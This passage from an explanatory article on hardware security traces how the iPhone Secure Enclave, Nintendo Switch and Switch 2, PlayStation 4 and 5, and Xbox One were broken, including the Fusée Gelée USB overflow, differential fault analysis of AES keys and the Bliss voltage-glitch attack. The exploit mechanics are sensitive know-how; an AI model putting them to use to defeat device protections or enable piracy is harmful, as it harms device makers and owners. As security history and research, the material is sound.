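Ten months later, on 24 July 2020, Xu Hao of Team Pangu, a Chinese group known for its iPhone exploits, presented a flaw in the Enclave at a conference in Shanghai, according to AppleInsider's *Security Enclave vulnerability seems scary, but won't affect most iPhone users*. Apple could not correct the flaw in existing chips because it was in the Enclave's boot ROM.

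In August a researcher called littlelailo explained the error, which was named blackbird (littlelailo (2020), *Prove that I had blackbird*). The Enclave uses part of the phone's working memory, and at start-up the main processor sets the boundaries of that part. The Enclave's boot ROM then checks them, since an attacker who controls the main processor might set them wrongly. But the check dropped the highest digits of each address, while the circuit that protects the memory kept them. Suppose the correct boundary is 1,234, the attacker sets 501,234, and the check reads only the last four digits. The boundary then looks correct, but the circuit protects a different area, so the attacker can write to the Enclave's memory and run code on the Enclave. The Xbox 360's hypervisor had the same kind of flaw in 2006.

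The boundaries lock once start-up is complete, so a malicious app or web page could not use the flaw, as axi0mX pointed out in comments quoted by AppleInsider. The attacker first had to control the main processor during start-up, which checkm8 made possible. Soon after Pangu's talk, Luca Todesco, who helped develop a tool based on checkm8, showed the flaw and checkm8 working together, according to iDownloadBlog's *Luca Todesco teases SEPROM code execution with checkra1n* (2020).

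According to The iPhone Wiki's *blackbird Exploit*, the combination worked on the A8, A9 and A10, and on the T2 security chip in Apple's computers. The three A-series chips had been in iPhones for between almost four and almost six years. The iPhone 8 and X, which use the A11, were also vulnerable to checkm8 but are not listed as affected by the combination. One reason may be that the attack on the A10 restores old memory contents, which the A11 detects.

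The separation between the two processors on these chips had now been broken, but that did not reveal the passcode. Apple designed the encryption circuit so that even the Enclave's own software can use the UID but never read it. An attacker running code on the Enclave could presumably remove the limit on attempts, but would still have to make every guess on that phone, at about 80 milliseconds each. Finding a six-digit passcode would take less than a day, while a random ten-digit one could take years. For phones released from autumn 2020, Apple moved the count of wrong attempts into the separate storage chip, out of reach of code running on the Enclave.

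## Nintendo Switch and Switch 2, 2017 to 2026

For the Switch, which launched on 3 March 2017, Nintendo used Nvidia's Tegra X1, a chip that had been on the market since 2015. Anyone who wanted to study the chip could buy Google's Pixel C tablet or Nvidia's Shield box, both mentioned in SiliconANGLE's *‘Unpatchable’ Nvidia Tegra X-1 flaw affects Nintendo Switch and other devices* (2018). Nvidia also sold a development board with the chip and published detailed manuals for programmers. Apple, by contrast, designs the iPhone's main chip itself and sells it only inside its own products.

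### What the manuals gave away

Nintendo wrote its own operating system for the Switch, and the hackers who attacked it considered it one of the most secure they had seen. Three of them, Plutoo, Derrek and Naehrwert, still showed their own code running on the console at the Chaos Communication Congress in December 2017, nine months after launch according to Hackaday (2017).

The hackers got much of their help from Nvidia's documentation. The Tegra X1 has a unit called the SMMU, which limits the memory that the graphics processor and other components can reach. Someone who controls the graphics processor and can bypass the SMMU can rewrite the kernel's memory. HotHardware's *Nintendo Switch Homebrew Launcher Could Allow Custom Software Via NVIDIA Backdoor* quotes Plutoo as saying, "Just search for ‘bypass the SMMU’ in the documentation." The hackers kept their kernel exploit to themselves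 but promised a launcher for hobbyists' programs on system version 3.0.0, according to *Nintendo Switch Kernel exploit 34c3 presentation*.

The hackers also extracted the boot ROM code, which the chip normally hides before it starts the next program so that later software cannot read it. They glitched the chip during start-up and copied the code before the chip could hide it. *Methodically Defeating Nintendo Switch Security* (2019) calls this kind of analysis essential to defeating the console's root of trust. The glitch affects only one console, but every console has the same boot ROM code, so any mistake found in it is present in all of them.

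Plutooo and Derrek had already extracted the root key in 2017, as plutooo recalls in *Full key extraction of NVIDIA™ TSEC*. They got in through the browser, then exploited a mistake in the part of the boot ROM that wakes the console from sleep. The key had lasted less than ten months from the console's launch.

### The flaw in recovery mode, April 2018

Hackers could exploit the best-known Switch flaw without a glitch or a browser. Katherine Temkin of the hacking group ReSwitched called her exploit Fusée Gelée, and the group fail0verflow, which had broken the PlayStation 3, called its own ShofEL2. Temkin's *Vulnerability Disclosure* explains how the flaw works.

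The Tegra X1 has a recovery mode in which the boot ROM accepts software from a computer over USB. A computer can ask a USB device for its status, and the request states the most data the computer will accept. The correct answer is two bytes long, so the device should send two bytes, or fewer if the computer requested fewer. For one kind of status request, Nvidia's code always used the amount requested, which could be up to 65,535 bytes.

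Before replying to a status request, the boot ROM copied the number of bytes the request specified into a short buffer. If that number was too large, the copy ran past the end of the buffer and overwrote the stack, which holds the address where a program continues after it finishes a task. An attacker could also choose the copied data, because the boot ROM checked the signature on a recovery command only after the whole command had arrived. The attacker could send most of a command with a program inside it, leave it unfinished so that the signature was never checked, and then make an oversized status request. The attacker's data replaced the address on the stack, and the boot ROM ran the attacker's program.

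The chip had not yet locked anything at that point, so the program could read the boot ROM and the keys in the fuses. A single mistake therefore gave attackers both boot-level control and the root key. The boot ROM also lacked the usual protections against overwritten memory, which Temkin thinks Nvidia left out to keep the code simple and save space. Plutoo later wrote that any kid could carry out the attack with some aluminium foil and a USB cable.

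Nvidia could patch the boot ROM by storing small corrections in fuses, but the factory burns another fuse at the end of production that blocks any further patches. Nvidia could therefore fix the chips it had yet to make, but for consoles already sold, Temkin's report says that "no solution is proposed". MITRE, an American research organisation, cites the Switch in *TID-220*, its entry on roots of trust that cannot be updated, and warns that owners may have to retire and replace such devices.

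Several groups found the flaw independently. In *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit*, fail0verflow calls the bug "so obvious" that somebody was bound to release it, and worries that a team selling piracy modchips might do so first. Temkin had the same worry about Team Xecuter, which was already advertising a Switch product. She planned to publish on 15 June 2018, or earlier if anyone else did. According to Android Authority, fail0verflow had given Google 90 days' notice, ending on 25 April. Both exploits came out in the last week of April, almost fourteen months after the console's launch.

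The chip had been on sale for about three years by then. Hackers had less reason to look for such a flaw in the Shield, because Nvidia let owners install other software on it. Once the flaw was public, it could also be used on the Shield, and yifan.lu's *Unbricking SHIELD TV (2015) with a Bootrom Exploit* (2022) describes using it to revive a Shield that no longer started.

Nintendo had sold nearly 18 million Switches by the end of March 2018, all of them vulnerable. It is less clear how much the flaw cost the company. Walker (2026), in *Nintendo Shuts Down Switch 2 Jailbreak, Sending Hackers Back To Square One*, says that "vanishingly few" of the owners who could have used the flaw did, and that game sales still broke Nintendo's records.

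### A second processor to the rescue

In November 2018 Nintendo released system version 6.2.0 to try to regain control of the consoles it had already sold. The update made the TSEC, a separate security processor in the Tegra X1, part of the start-up sequence. The TSEC has its own protected memory, its own keys and its own check on the programs it runs. It stopped and reset the processor that ran the boot ROM, decrypted the next loader and restarted that processor with the clean copy. An attacker who had taken over the boot ROM would lose control at the reset, and the loader depended on keys that nobody had yet extracted.

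Plutoo thinks this would have been the greatest comeback in console security history if the TSEC's start-up had not contained many flaws. In November 2021 the hackers Hexkyz and SciresM described attacks that let them use the TSEC's keys without being able to read them. Plutoo then revealed that he had obtained the keys themselves some time earlier and kept the result private.

His method was a form of glitching that needed no extra equipment. The Tegra X1 can signal the console's power chip to change its voltage, a feature meant to save energy. Plutoo already controlled the main processor through the USB flaw, so he used it to lower the voltage until the TSEC's encryption circuit began to make errors while the main processor kept running. Encryption switches many transistors at once, which makes the local power supply less steady.

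Wrong results can reveal a key through a technique called differential fault analysis. The cipher, AES, scrambles data in ten rounds. In the last round, leaving aside a reshuffling of the bytes, it replaces each byte x using a public table S and combines the result with a key byte k:

c = S(x) ⊕ k

Suppose a fault changes x by an error e just before this step. The output is then

c′ = S(x ⊕ e) ⊕ k

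Combining the correct and the faulty output removes the key byte:

c ⊕ c′ = S(x) ⊕ S(x ⊕ e)

The attacker knows the left side of the equation and the whole table S. If the fault flipped one bit, e has eight possible values, and on average only about nine of the 256 values of x fit the equation. Each gives one candidate for the key byte, k = c ⊕ S(x). Two or three different faults usually leave a single candidate. Repeating this for all 16 bytes gives the last round's key, from which the attacker can calculate the original key.

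Plutoo collected a few thousand faulty results and ran a script that Yifan Lu had used in 2019 to extract keys from Sony's PlayStation Vita. The keys he recovered included the one used to sign the TSEC's own programs. The TSEC had protected the Switch's start-up sequence for at most three years before its root keys were exposed. Hackers got past the TSEC's own start-up in less time.

### Modchips for the corrected consoles

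Consoles with a patched boot ROM started going on sale in mid-2018. Nintendo released a Switch with longer battery life in August 2019 and the smaller Switch Lite in September, both with a revised chip. The USB exploit did not work on any of these consoles.

Team Xecuter had been selling a USB device and software for the older consoles since June 2018. In 2020 it released two small circuit boards, SX Core and SX Lite, for consoles with corrected USB code. The buyer soldered the board inside the console, where it glitched the chip's power supply while the boot ROM was checking the next program. The correction did not prevent this attack, which worked on the same principle as the Xbox 360's reset glitch.

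In October 2020 American prosecutors announced charges against three alleged members of Team Xecuter. They described Max Louarn, a Frenchman, as the leader. Yuanning Chen allegedly handled manufacturing in China, and Gary Bowser, a Canadian, ran websites that promoted the group's devices. Police had arrested Bowser in the Dominican Republic. He pleaded guilty in October 2021 and agreed to pay Nintendo $4.5 million. In February 2022 a federal judge in Seattle sentenced him to 40 months in prison. He agreed to pay Nintendo another $10 million to settle a civil suit.

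The prosecution ended Team Xecuter's sales, and for a while modchips became scarce and expensive. But the boards already sold contained everything a competitor needed. Chinese manufacturers copied the circuit and hobbyists published replacement software for it. In early 2023 a hobbyist released Picofly, a program that does the same job on a general-purpose board with the RP2040, a chip from the British company Raspberry Pi that costs about a dollar. The prices are approximate and leave out fitting:

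| Date | Product or method | Works on | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Researchers' own glitching equipment | One console on a workbench | Not for sale |
| June 2018 | Team Xecuter's USB device and software | Consoles with the USB flaw | $50 |
| 2020 | SX Core and SX Lite | Corrected consoles too | $50 |
| 2021 | Copies under the name Hwfly | Corrected consoles too | Often over $100 at first |
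| 2023 | Picofly on an RP2040 board | Corrected consoles too | Under $5 |

Glitching the Switch went from a conference demonstration to a commercial product in about two and a half years, and to a part costing a few dollars in a little over five. The court case removed one seller, but the method was already known. The attack is still a class break, but somebody has to open each console and solder very fine wires, and a beginner can easily ruin it. Almost all of the cost per device is now the technician's time.

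### What changed in the Switch 2

The Switch 2 went on sale on 5 June 2025 with a new Nvidia chip. Around that time, Nvidia gave a fifteen-minute talk on how it secures its newer processors. *I watched NVIDIA's security keynote*, a summary by the hobbyist jpeisach, lists protection against glitching, monitors that halt the system when something goes wrong, and a small "separation kernel" that keeps code in its proper place and order. Nvidia's designers evidently had modchips in mind. The summary is second-hand and does not establish how many of these features are in the console.

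Nintendo's software is also harder to attack, especially the browser, which had been an easy way into the first Switch. *jailbreaking the switch 2* (Hajhamid, 2026) describes three obstacles. The processor can run the browser's code but programs cannot read it, so an attacker cannot search it for useful fragments. Stored addresses carry a short cryptographic signature that exposes forgeries. Most calls from one part of the program to another check that the destination is of the expected type. Nintendo has also added a legal deterrent by reserving the right in its user agreement to disable a modified console.

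### Two breaks that stayed inside an application

The first Switch 2 exploit appeared within a day of the console's launch. Morales reports in *Hackers discover Nintendo Switch 2 exploit one day after launch* that David Buchanan used a weakness in a shared software library to draw a checkerboard on the screen. Buchanan overwrote the addresses that determine where a program continues, so that it ran fragments of its own code in an order he chose. Notebookcheck pointed out that the exploit executed no new code, and Buchanan said it had no practical use. He could not prove that he wasn't playing a YouTube video, but other developers confirmed the exploit.

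In July 2026 a developer called Gezine announced a more useful exploit, which worked offline and on every system version of both consoles. The earlier method relied on a modified saved game, which owners could transfer to the console only through Nintendo's online service. That service requires the latest system version, so anyone who used the method would first have installed Nintendo's newest fixes, including any for the flaws needed to go further. Gezine's exploit removed that problem, according to Notebookcheck's *Switch 2*.

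Both were userland breaks. The Switch 2 runs each application in a sandbox that blocks access to other programs and most of the system. An attacker inside the sandbox cannot replace the operating system or start copied games, and needs a second flaw to escape.

### The jailbreak of October 2026

Sammy Hajhamid published that second flaw, along with a new entry point, on 22 October 2026, sixteen and a half months after the Switch 2 launched. He did much of the work with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. He connected a Switch and a Switch 2 to equipment that let Codex see the screen and send controller input, and added a small motorised lever to press the power button after a crash. Codex got some control over the browser, but not enough to be useful.

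Hajhamid then turned to games written for the first Switch, which the Switch 2 can also run. He expected them to lack the newer protections, and he could decrypt them and read their code because hackers had broken the old console's root of trust. In SmileBASIC 4, a game for writing programs, Codex found a check that added two numbers but did not handle sums too large to store. Such a sum wrapped round to a negative number and passed the check, which gave control of the game.

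He attacked the system's file service to get out of the sandbox. He could not read the Switch 2's version, but guessed that it resembled the one on the first Switch. The service copied file paths into a block of memory that was too small for long paths, and the overflow let him take over the service. The whole jailbreak took about two weeks of substantial effort.

Because the first Switch's security had already been broken, he could read both the games and the old file service, and both helped him. A console that must run its predecessor's software also inherits some of its predecessor's weaknesses, even on a completely new chip.

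The jailbreak gives more control than a userland break but less than a kernel break. Much of the Switch 2's operating system consists of separate services, and Hajhamid controlled some of them but not the kernel. According to Hüber, in *Nintendo Switch 2*, that was enough to modify games and, by 26 October, for others to copy whole games to a PC, still without kernel access. The owner has to repeat the attack each time the console starts.

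Nintendo soon removed SmileBASIC 4 from its shop, and on 10 November it blocked the sandbox escape with system version 23.5.0, a repair that took 19 days. According to a developer quoted in *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit* (Doolan, 2026), attackers can still use flaws in SmileBASIC and *Civilization VII* to take control of those games, but can no longer escape from them.

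An update protects only the consoles that install it. On 25 November, GamesRadar+'s *The era of Switch 2 piracy is here* reported an experimental tool, made with substantial help from Anthropic's model Claude, that lets jailbroken consoles play copied games. It supported few games. Two weeks earlier, Walker had written that the next break could be many years away. That looks optimistic for the software, given how quickly one person with an AI agent had found the last break.

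By 5 December 2026, 18 months after the Switch 2 went on sale, there was no publicly known break of its kernel, start-up code or root keys. Hackers had broken the first Switch sooner, showing a kernel break after less than ten months and publishing its boot ROM flaw after fourteen. However, Nintendo pays people who report flaws to it, so some flaws may become public only when Nintendo fixes them.

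## PlayStation 4, PlayStation 5 and Xbox One, 2013 to 2026

Sony and Microsoft had AMD design custom chips for the PlayStation 4 and the Xbox One, whereas Nintendo built the Switch around a chip that was already on sale in other products. The PlayStation 4 and the Xbox One both came out in November 2013, and both companies stayed with AMD for their next consoles. Although the two consoles shared a chip supplier, hackers have taken over the PlayStation 4's kernel many times, while nobody published a kernel break of the Xbox One until 2024.

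In 2019 Tony Chen of Microsoft said that no one had pirated games or cheated on either the PlayStation 4 or the Xbox One in almost six years, longer than any earlier console had lasted. But the PlayStation 4 lasted only about two years if running unauthorised code counts as a break, because the group fail0verflow showed Linux running on one in December 2015.

### PlayStation 4: new exploits, new updates

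Attacks on the PlayStation 4 have often needed two flaws, one in the web browser to take control of it and one in the kernel to escape the browser's sandbox. TheOfficialFloW published an attack, *PPPwn*, that bypasses the browser. The attacker connects the console to a computer with a network cable, and the computer imitates an internet provider's equipment. The kernel itself handles this type of connection, so a single flaw there is enough to take control of the kernel. The exploit covered system versions 8.00 to 11.00.

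Sony could close such holes with updates. Owners who wanted to keep a modified console had to stay on an old version and, as Prado notes, lost access to PlayStation Network, Sony's online service. In May 2025 hackers released another kernel exploit, Lapse. According to *PS5/PS4 “Lapse” Kernel exploit released* (2025), the flaw it used was present in PlayStation 4 versions up to 12.02 and PlayStation 5 versions up to 10.01. The first release worked only on a few PlayStation 4 versions, and hackers still had to adapt it to the other versions. On the newest, they also needed a userland exploit to start from.

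Fail0verflow also attacked the hardware, starting with the southbridge, the console's support chip. *PS4 Aux Hax 1* describes how the group replaced the southbridge's flash memory with a programmable chip that imitated it. The group could then change the contents quickly and restart the board repeatedly to see how the southbridge reacted. Fail0verflow later found a way to run its own code on the southbridge of every PlayStation 4 model then available, without first taking over the main processor.

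The boot ROM in the PlayStation 4's main processor still has no known public break after thirteen years. By that measure the PlayStation 4 has outlasted the Xbox One, but this is weak evidence that its boot ROM is stronger. Control of the kernel already gave PlayStation hackers most of what they wanted, so they had little reason to attack the boot ROM.

### The PlayStation 5's hypervisor

Sony put a hypervisor beneath the kernel of the PlayStation 5, which went on sale in November 2020. PS5 Wiki's *Hypervisor*, a hobbyists' reference page, explains what it protects. An ordinary kernel keeps tables that determine which memory a program may read, change or execute, and an attacker who controls the kernel can rewrite them. The PlayStation 5's hypervisor keeps a second set of tables that the kernel cannot change, and every memory access must satisfy both sets. It uses these tables to make the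 kernel's code execute-only, so the processor can run the code but no program can read or alter it. It also guards the processor settings that could turn such protections off. The kernel can make only 16 different requests to the hypervisor, far fewer than on the PlayStation 3, so an attacker has fewer to try.

The first public kernel exploit came in October 2022, not quite two years after launch, but this design limited what it could do. Its developer, known as SpecterDev, could read and change the kernel's data but could not add or run new code. The exploit worked about 30 percent of the time and could turn on a hidden debug menu, according to *Released! PS5 Kernel exploit + Webkit vulnerability for Firmware 4.03* (2022). Hackers then found a way to do more without breaking the hypervisor. A program called kstuff paused the kernel at chosen points and changed the values it was using, so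 that the unaltered code produced different results (*PS5* (2024), on the hobbyists' site Wololo).

In October 2024, almost four years after the PlayStation 5 launched, SpecterDev's *Byepervisor* (2024) presented a break of the console's hypervisor. PS5Dev's page for the code, also titled *Byepervisor*, describes two separate flaws, both of which came from data that the hypervisor shared with the kernel.

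One weakness was in the table the hypervisor uses to find the code for each request. The kernel could write to this table, so an attacker who controlled the kernel could replace an address and redirect the hypervisor to other code. Attackers defeated the Xbox 360's hypervisor in 2006 with a false entry in the same kind of table, but they had to make the hypervisor look in the wrong place.

The other flaw involved a debugging option in the settings for Sony's testers. If the option was on when the hypervisor started, the hypervisor left the kernel's code readable and writable. Waking the console from sleep restarted the hypervisor but did not reset the option. An attacker who controlled the kernel could therefore read and change its code by turning the option on, putting the console to sleep and waking it again.

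Both flaws affected only system versions up to 2.50, which were at least two years old by then, so few owners could use them. They were more useful to researchers, who could now read the kernel's code and decrypt Sony's system libraries.

### The boot ROM keys of 31 December 2025

On 31 December 2025, keys from the PlayStation 5's boot ROM appeared online, according to Notebookcheck's *Sony faces an unfixable PS5 vulnerability as BootROM keys are dumped*. Some of the press treated this as the end of the console's security, including HotHardware's *Sony Faces Unpatchable PS5 Jailbreak Threat After ROM Keys Leak*, which said that the console had "essentially been cracked". The CyberSec Guru's *PS5 ROM Keys Leaked* (2026), on which much of the coverage relied, claimed that anyone with the keys could sign their own start-up software.

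That claim is mistaken because the leaked keys can decrypt the loader, the next program to run, but can't sign it. A hacker can use them to read the loader, change it and encrypt it again. The boot ROM will still reject the changed loader because it no longer matches Sony's signature. Signing it again would take Sony's private key, which a console doesn't need to contain.

The PlayStation 5 leak was much less serious than the PlayStation 3 leak of 2011, which included a private signing key. It was more like the 2017 release of the iPhone's Secure Enclave firmware key, which let researchers read Apple's code but not replace it. 3DTested's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* was more accurate than most of the coverage. It described the keys as a starting point for studying how the console boots, and warned that they did not amount to a jailbreak.

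Sony cannot change the leaked keys in chips it has already sold, so hackers can also read any later loader that those chips have to decrypt. If they find a mistake in how the boot ROM handles the loader, Sony cannot correct that either.

The keys had probably been in private hands for much longer. In November 2021, when the console was not quite a year old, fail0verflow said it had obtained PlayStation 5 root keys (Schneier, 2021, *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5*), but it did not publish them. By the public record, the root keys therefore held for just over five years, but if fail0verflow's claim was true, they held for less than one year.

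### What followed in 2026

Hackers made more progress against the PlayStation 5 in 2026 than in any earlier year, mostly through flaws in the kernel and hypervisor. In March the security engineer Andy Nguyen showed a PlayStation 5 running *Grand Theft Auto V* under Linux. He then released the Linux loader for original-model consoles on system versions 3.00 to 4.51 and ruled out support for version 6.00 and later, according to Tom's Hardware's *PS5 Linux loader goes public, turning ‘Phat’ consoles into full Linux PCs* (2026).

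Hackers soon found flaws in newer versions too. In early September a hacker called Jordy announced two use-after-free flaws, the same type of error as in the iPhone's boot ROM. Jordy had reported them through HackerOne, a company that runs reward schemes for finding flaws, but was not paid because somebody else had reported them first. Jordy then promised to make the exploit public, according to *PS5 Might Have A Real And Dangerous Jailbreak Coming Soon* (Parreno, 2026). A reward scheme can keep a flaw secret until the maker fixes it, but it gives the second person who finds the flaw no reason to stay silent.

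At the end of the month an exploit called Relapse came out for firmware versions 7.00 to 13.60 on both the PlayStation 5 and the more powerful PlayStation 5 Pro (Connor, *New PS5 jailbreak means almost every console can now be unlocked*, 2026). It could run the latest games (TechSpot, *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version*, 2026). The same day, Sony stopped consoles with versions below 14.00 from signing in to PlayStation Network, according to PlayGround.ru's *PS5 получила новый джейлбрейк для прошивок вплоть до 13.60*. Owners of consoles on 13.60 now had to choose between the jailbreak and online play. Harper (2026), in *A New PS5 Jailbreak Is Here, But Think Twice*, advised people looking forward to *Grand Theft Auto VI* to consider the risks first.

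Two weeks later, a new hypervisor exploit also reached version 13.60 (Matteo, 2026, *Le jailbreak de la PS5 franchit un cap décisif avec un exploit*). By November, the Linux project supported most versions from 3.00 to 13.60, including on the newer Slim and Pro models.

| Date | Exploit | What it broke | PlayStation 5 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | SpecterDev's first exploit | Kernel, data only | 4.03 |
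| October 2024 | Byepervisor | Hypervisor | Up to 2.50 |
| May 2025 | Lapse | Kernel | Up to 10.01 |
| 2026 | Nguyen's Linux loader, first release | Hypervisor | 3.00 to 4.51 |
| September 2026 | Relapse | Kernel | 7.00 to 13.60 |
| October 2026 | New hypervisor exploit | Hypervisor | Up to 13.60 |

These breaks also show how little the leaked keys gave hackers directly. Anyone able to sign start-up code could install Linux permanently, but owners still have to run the exploit again each time they want to use Linux. According to the ps5-linux project page, the method relies on hypervisor flaws that Sony has already corrected, and the project will not support version 14.00 or later. Reading the decrypted loader may have helped somebody find those flaws, though the page does not mention it. Six years after launch, hackers have broken the PlayStation 5's kernel and hypervisor and obtained its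 root keys on older versions. Sony can still repair the software with an update, and no boot-level break is public yet.

### What Microsoft expected of Xbox One attackers

Chen began working on Xbox security in 2011 and helped design the Xbox One's chip with AMD, according to Microsoft's *Tony Chen*. His team assumed that a hostile owner could connect anything to any pin of the chip and imitate every other part of the console. The team aimed only to make an attack cost more than about $600. It therefore didn't try to defend against attacks that required a chip manufacturer's analysis equipment, because someone who wanted free games would not spend thousands of dollars on it.

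That last assumption is the weakest, because in a class break only the first attacker needs the equipment. 3mdeb summarise an example from Chen himself, in which a group bought several Xboxes, stripped a chip layer by layer and worked out where to drill to disable a protection. The console was probably the Xbox 360. A commenter in crtasm's Hacker News thread *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* recalls that one way around that console's copy protection was to drill into a chip to a precise depth.

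The Xbox One's main defence was a small security processor inside the AMD chip. It starts before the main processor, checks and decrypts each program in the chain of trust, and enforces the fuses that block old versions. It also keeps a record of the hash of each program it has started. A global key, the same in every console, protects the first loader and plays a part in decrypting games, but only the boot ROM can use it. The hardware then hides the key until the next restart. Later keys work the same way, each available only at the stage that needs it, so an attacker who breaks into the kernel finds that the most valuable keys have gone. (Some secrets do differ from console to console. Each disc drive works only with its own circuit board, for example.)

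The console decrypts a game inside the chip and encrypts it again with a different key before storing it in working memory. System files come in sealed, read-only packages that updates replace in full, so switching the console off and on returns it to a trusted state.

Microsoft also planned for some of these layers to fail. The keys change as the system changes, so an attacker who breaks one version of the kernel or hypervisor still cannot decrypt or run later ones. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the summary of a conference talk, explains that Microsoft could replace everything except the boot ROM. Chen called a boot ROM bug the only software mistake that Microsoft could not recover from. The boot ROM contained only about 19 kilobytes of code, and Microsoft checked it thoroughly.

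### The limited exploit of 2024

The Xbox One runs games in one operating system and its menus and apps in another, both on top of a host system and a hypervisor. In 2024 hackers published Collateral Damage, an exploit that took over the kernel of the menu and app system on the Xbox One and its successors, the Xbox Series consoles.

The exploit came more than ten years after the Xbox One's launch and did not reach the host system, so landr0id, who wrote part of it, said in the Hacker News thread that its developers would probably not consider it a proper hack of the console. But it gave them access to decrypted games, which they had not expected. Microsoft had therefore begun to lose some of what the chip was supposed to protect while the hypervisor and the boot ROM were still intact.

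### The Bliss attack, March 2026

Markus Gaasedelen, a security researcher who had worked on the first Xbox, started working on the Xbox One's boot ROM in early 2024. He had never glitched a chip before. The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years* retells his RE//verse talk in detail.

The Xbox One offered neither the reset line nor the slowed-down processor that the Xbox 360's reset glitch had relied on. Its boot ROM could send out diagnostic codes showing how far start-up had got, but Microsoft had disabled them with fuses. Gaasedelen's remaining option was to lower the chip's supply voltage briefly and see what happened.

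**Finding the right moment.** He first recorded the chip's power use to learn which patterns belonged to the boot ROM. The recordings showed 37 random pauses, which took up about half of the roughly 300,000 instructions the boot ROM carried out. Because of these pauses, a voltage drop at a fixed time after power-on would hit a different instruction on every start.

Early in start-up, before most of the pauses, the boot ROM checks the fuses to determine whether to turn on the diagnostic codes. Gaasedelen glitched this check, which turned the codes back on. They did not give him control of anything, but they let him follow the boot ROM's progress and see how each glitch affected it.

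The boot ROM copies the beginning of the next loader from flash memory into the chip's own memory. The owner can write anything to the flash, so an attacker can choose the data being copied. During the copy, the processor holds this data in some of its registers (small internal stores). It then restores their earlier contents, including the address where the program should continue. A voltage drop at the right instant makes the restoring step fail, so the processor uses the attacker's data as the address and continues from there.

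This happens before the signature check, so the attacker's data does not need a valid signature. On many chips this would have completed the attack, but Microsoft had divided the boot ROM's memory into 12 regions and used a memory protection unit to confine each part of the program to the regions it needed. Gaasedelen could redirect the part that reads the flash, but his code could not get out of that part's region.

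He therefore also needed an earlier glitch to skip the memory protection. The boot ROM sets up the 12 memory regions one after another in a loop, then turns on the protection that separates them. If a voltage drop throws the processor out of the loop at the right point, the processor also skips the instruction that turns on the protection.

The signals he had used so far were not precise enough for this. The chip causes a slight electrical disturbance when it reads certain fuses just before start-up, and this gave him a better timing mark. He built a circuit to amplify the disturbance and timed the first voltage drop from it.

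The attack works only if both glitches succeed during the same startup. With the protection off, the settings that had worked for the second glitch no longer did, and Gaasedelen had to search for new ones. Machines restarted the console automatically, in runs of about 100,000 to several million attempts. Constant rewriting wore out several flash memory chips. He also used AI extensively to write programs that imitated the boot ROM and the parts around it, so that he could test attacks without the console.

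When both glitches succeed, the attacker's code overwrites the stored state of the security processor's most privileged program. The processor then returns from its task with full privileges, under the attacker's control. Gaasedelen read all the fuses and used the chip's encryption unit to decrypt the later loaders. An attacker can then change the hypervisor and everything above it.

### How often it works, and what it costs

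Each glitch succeeds about 1 percent of the time, according to Semiconductor Engineering. If the two are independent, the chance that both succeed in the same start is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000. Even 10,000 starts give only a 63 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰). The Xbox 360's reset glitch worked in one attempt out of four.

The CyberSec Guru gives a more encouraging figure, reporting that the attack succeeds within one to 30 minutes. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success, the console would have to start more than five times a second to average 30 minutes. This may be possible, because the boot ROM runs first and a failed attempt can end there. Gaasedelen may also have found settings that work more often than the published rates suggest. Further tuning could reduce the wait to a few seconds.

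The research took about two years, but repeating the attack takes only a cheap microcontroller, a few other parts and careful soldering. The parts cost far less than Microsoft's $600 figure. Gaasedelen broke the console from the outside, without the chip-factory equipment that Chen's team had left out of its calculations. The console was supposed to withstand this kind of attack.

The method is not yet a practical tool for piracy. Pure Xbox (2026) stresses that Microsoft cannot block it with an update, but hobbyists would still have to write modified system software and somebody would have to produce a convenient modchip. Gaasedelen says he has no interest in piracy and wants owners to be able to repair consoles with dead memory chips or disc drives, and to preserve games after the online shops close.

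### Later models

The attack works only on the original 2013 model. Its chip contained monitors to detect sudden voltage drops, but Microsoft had not switched them on, apparently because they were not ready in time. They were active by the end of 2014. *Hardening with Hardware*, a Microsoft presentation (Weston, 2018), lists protection against glitching among the features of the Xbox One X. Microsoft also split the security processor in two on the One S, the One X and the Series consoles, with one core controlling resets and the other handling security.

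Nobody has publicly broken the boot ROM of any of these later models, including the One S, which was released more than ten years ago, in August 2016. Gaasedelen suspects that an attacker could glitch the code that determines whether the monitors are used, but he has not tried it and does not plan to. The monitors may therefore be very effective or just untested.

The Xbox One shows that consoles with the same model name can have different levels of security. The chip had a better defence at launch, but Microsoft sold the console for about a year without using it. Consoles sold in that period will remain vulnerable for as long as they work.

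### Why it held for twelve years

Microsoft's David Weston called the Xbox One "the most secure product Microsoft has ever produced", quoted in OpenCritic's *The Xbox One, Once Dubbed Microsoft’s “Most Secure Product Ever”*. Many hackers agree the design was excellent, but some think the console lasted mainly because few people wanted to break it.

*The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* (2026), a blog post, argues that demand for an Xbox One hack was weak. Almost all of the console's games are also available on PC, where they are easier to copy, and the hardware had nothing unusual to attract researchers. The post is not a very careful source, since it mistakes Bliss for the hacker's name, but several people in the Hacker News discussion made the same point. PlayStation 4 hackers had more to gain, because Sony kept more of its games off the PC.

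The post also credits developer mode, an official setting that lets owners install their own programs, such as emulators of old consoles. One commenter remembered a Microsoft developer saying in a talk that this was deliberate, because hobbyists who could already run their own software would have no reason to work with pirates. Steil made the same argument about Linux on the PlayStation 3, but unlike Sony, Microsoft kept the option available.

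Developer mode cannot explain the whole twelve years, however, because Microsoft did not open it to ordinary owners until 2016, and by then hackers had already run Linux on the PlayStation 4. Users also complained that it gave programs only part of the console's memory, that Microsoft charged for it at first, and that it was unavailable on consoles banned from the online service. Microsoft later restricted emulators too, reportedly under pressure from Nintendo. Developer mode also did not offer what Gaasedelen wanted, since a program running in it cannot repair the console's start-up memory or decrypt its games.

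The methods attackers needed are evidence that the Xbox One's design protected it, because a lack of interest would not have made it harder to attack. On the PlayStation 4 and 5, attackers reached the kernel through ordinary software flaws within about two years. The only published kernel exploit for the Xbox One did not reach the host system. The first person to reach the lowest level of the system had found no bugs in the program that ran there, and got in by disturbing the chip's power supply while the program was running.

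It probably explains much of the delay. Nobody has published an account of a long, failed attack on the boot ROM, so we can't know how many people tried and gave up. The only attempt on record took one researcher, who was new to glitching, about two years on a version of the chip with its voltage monitors switched off. Those two years are a better guide to the strength of the 2013 chip than the twelve that passed before an attack succeeded.

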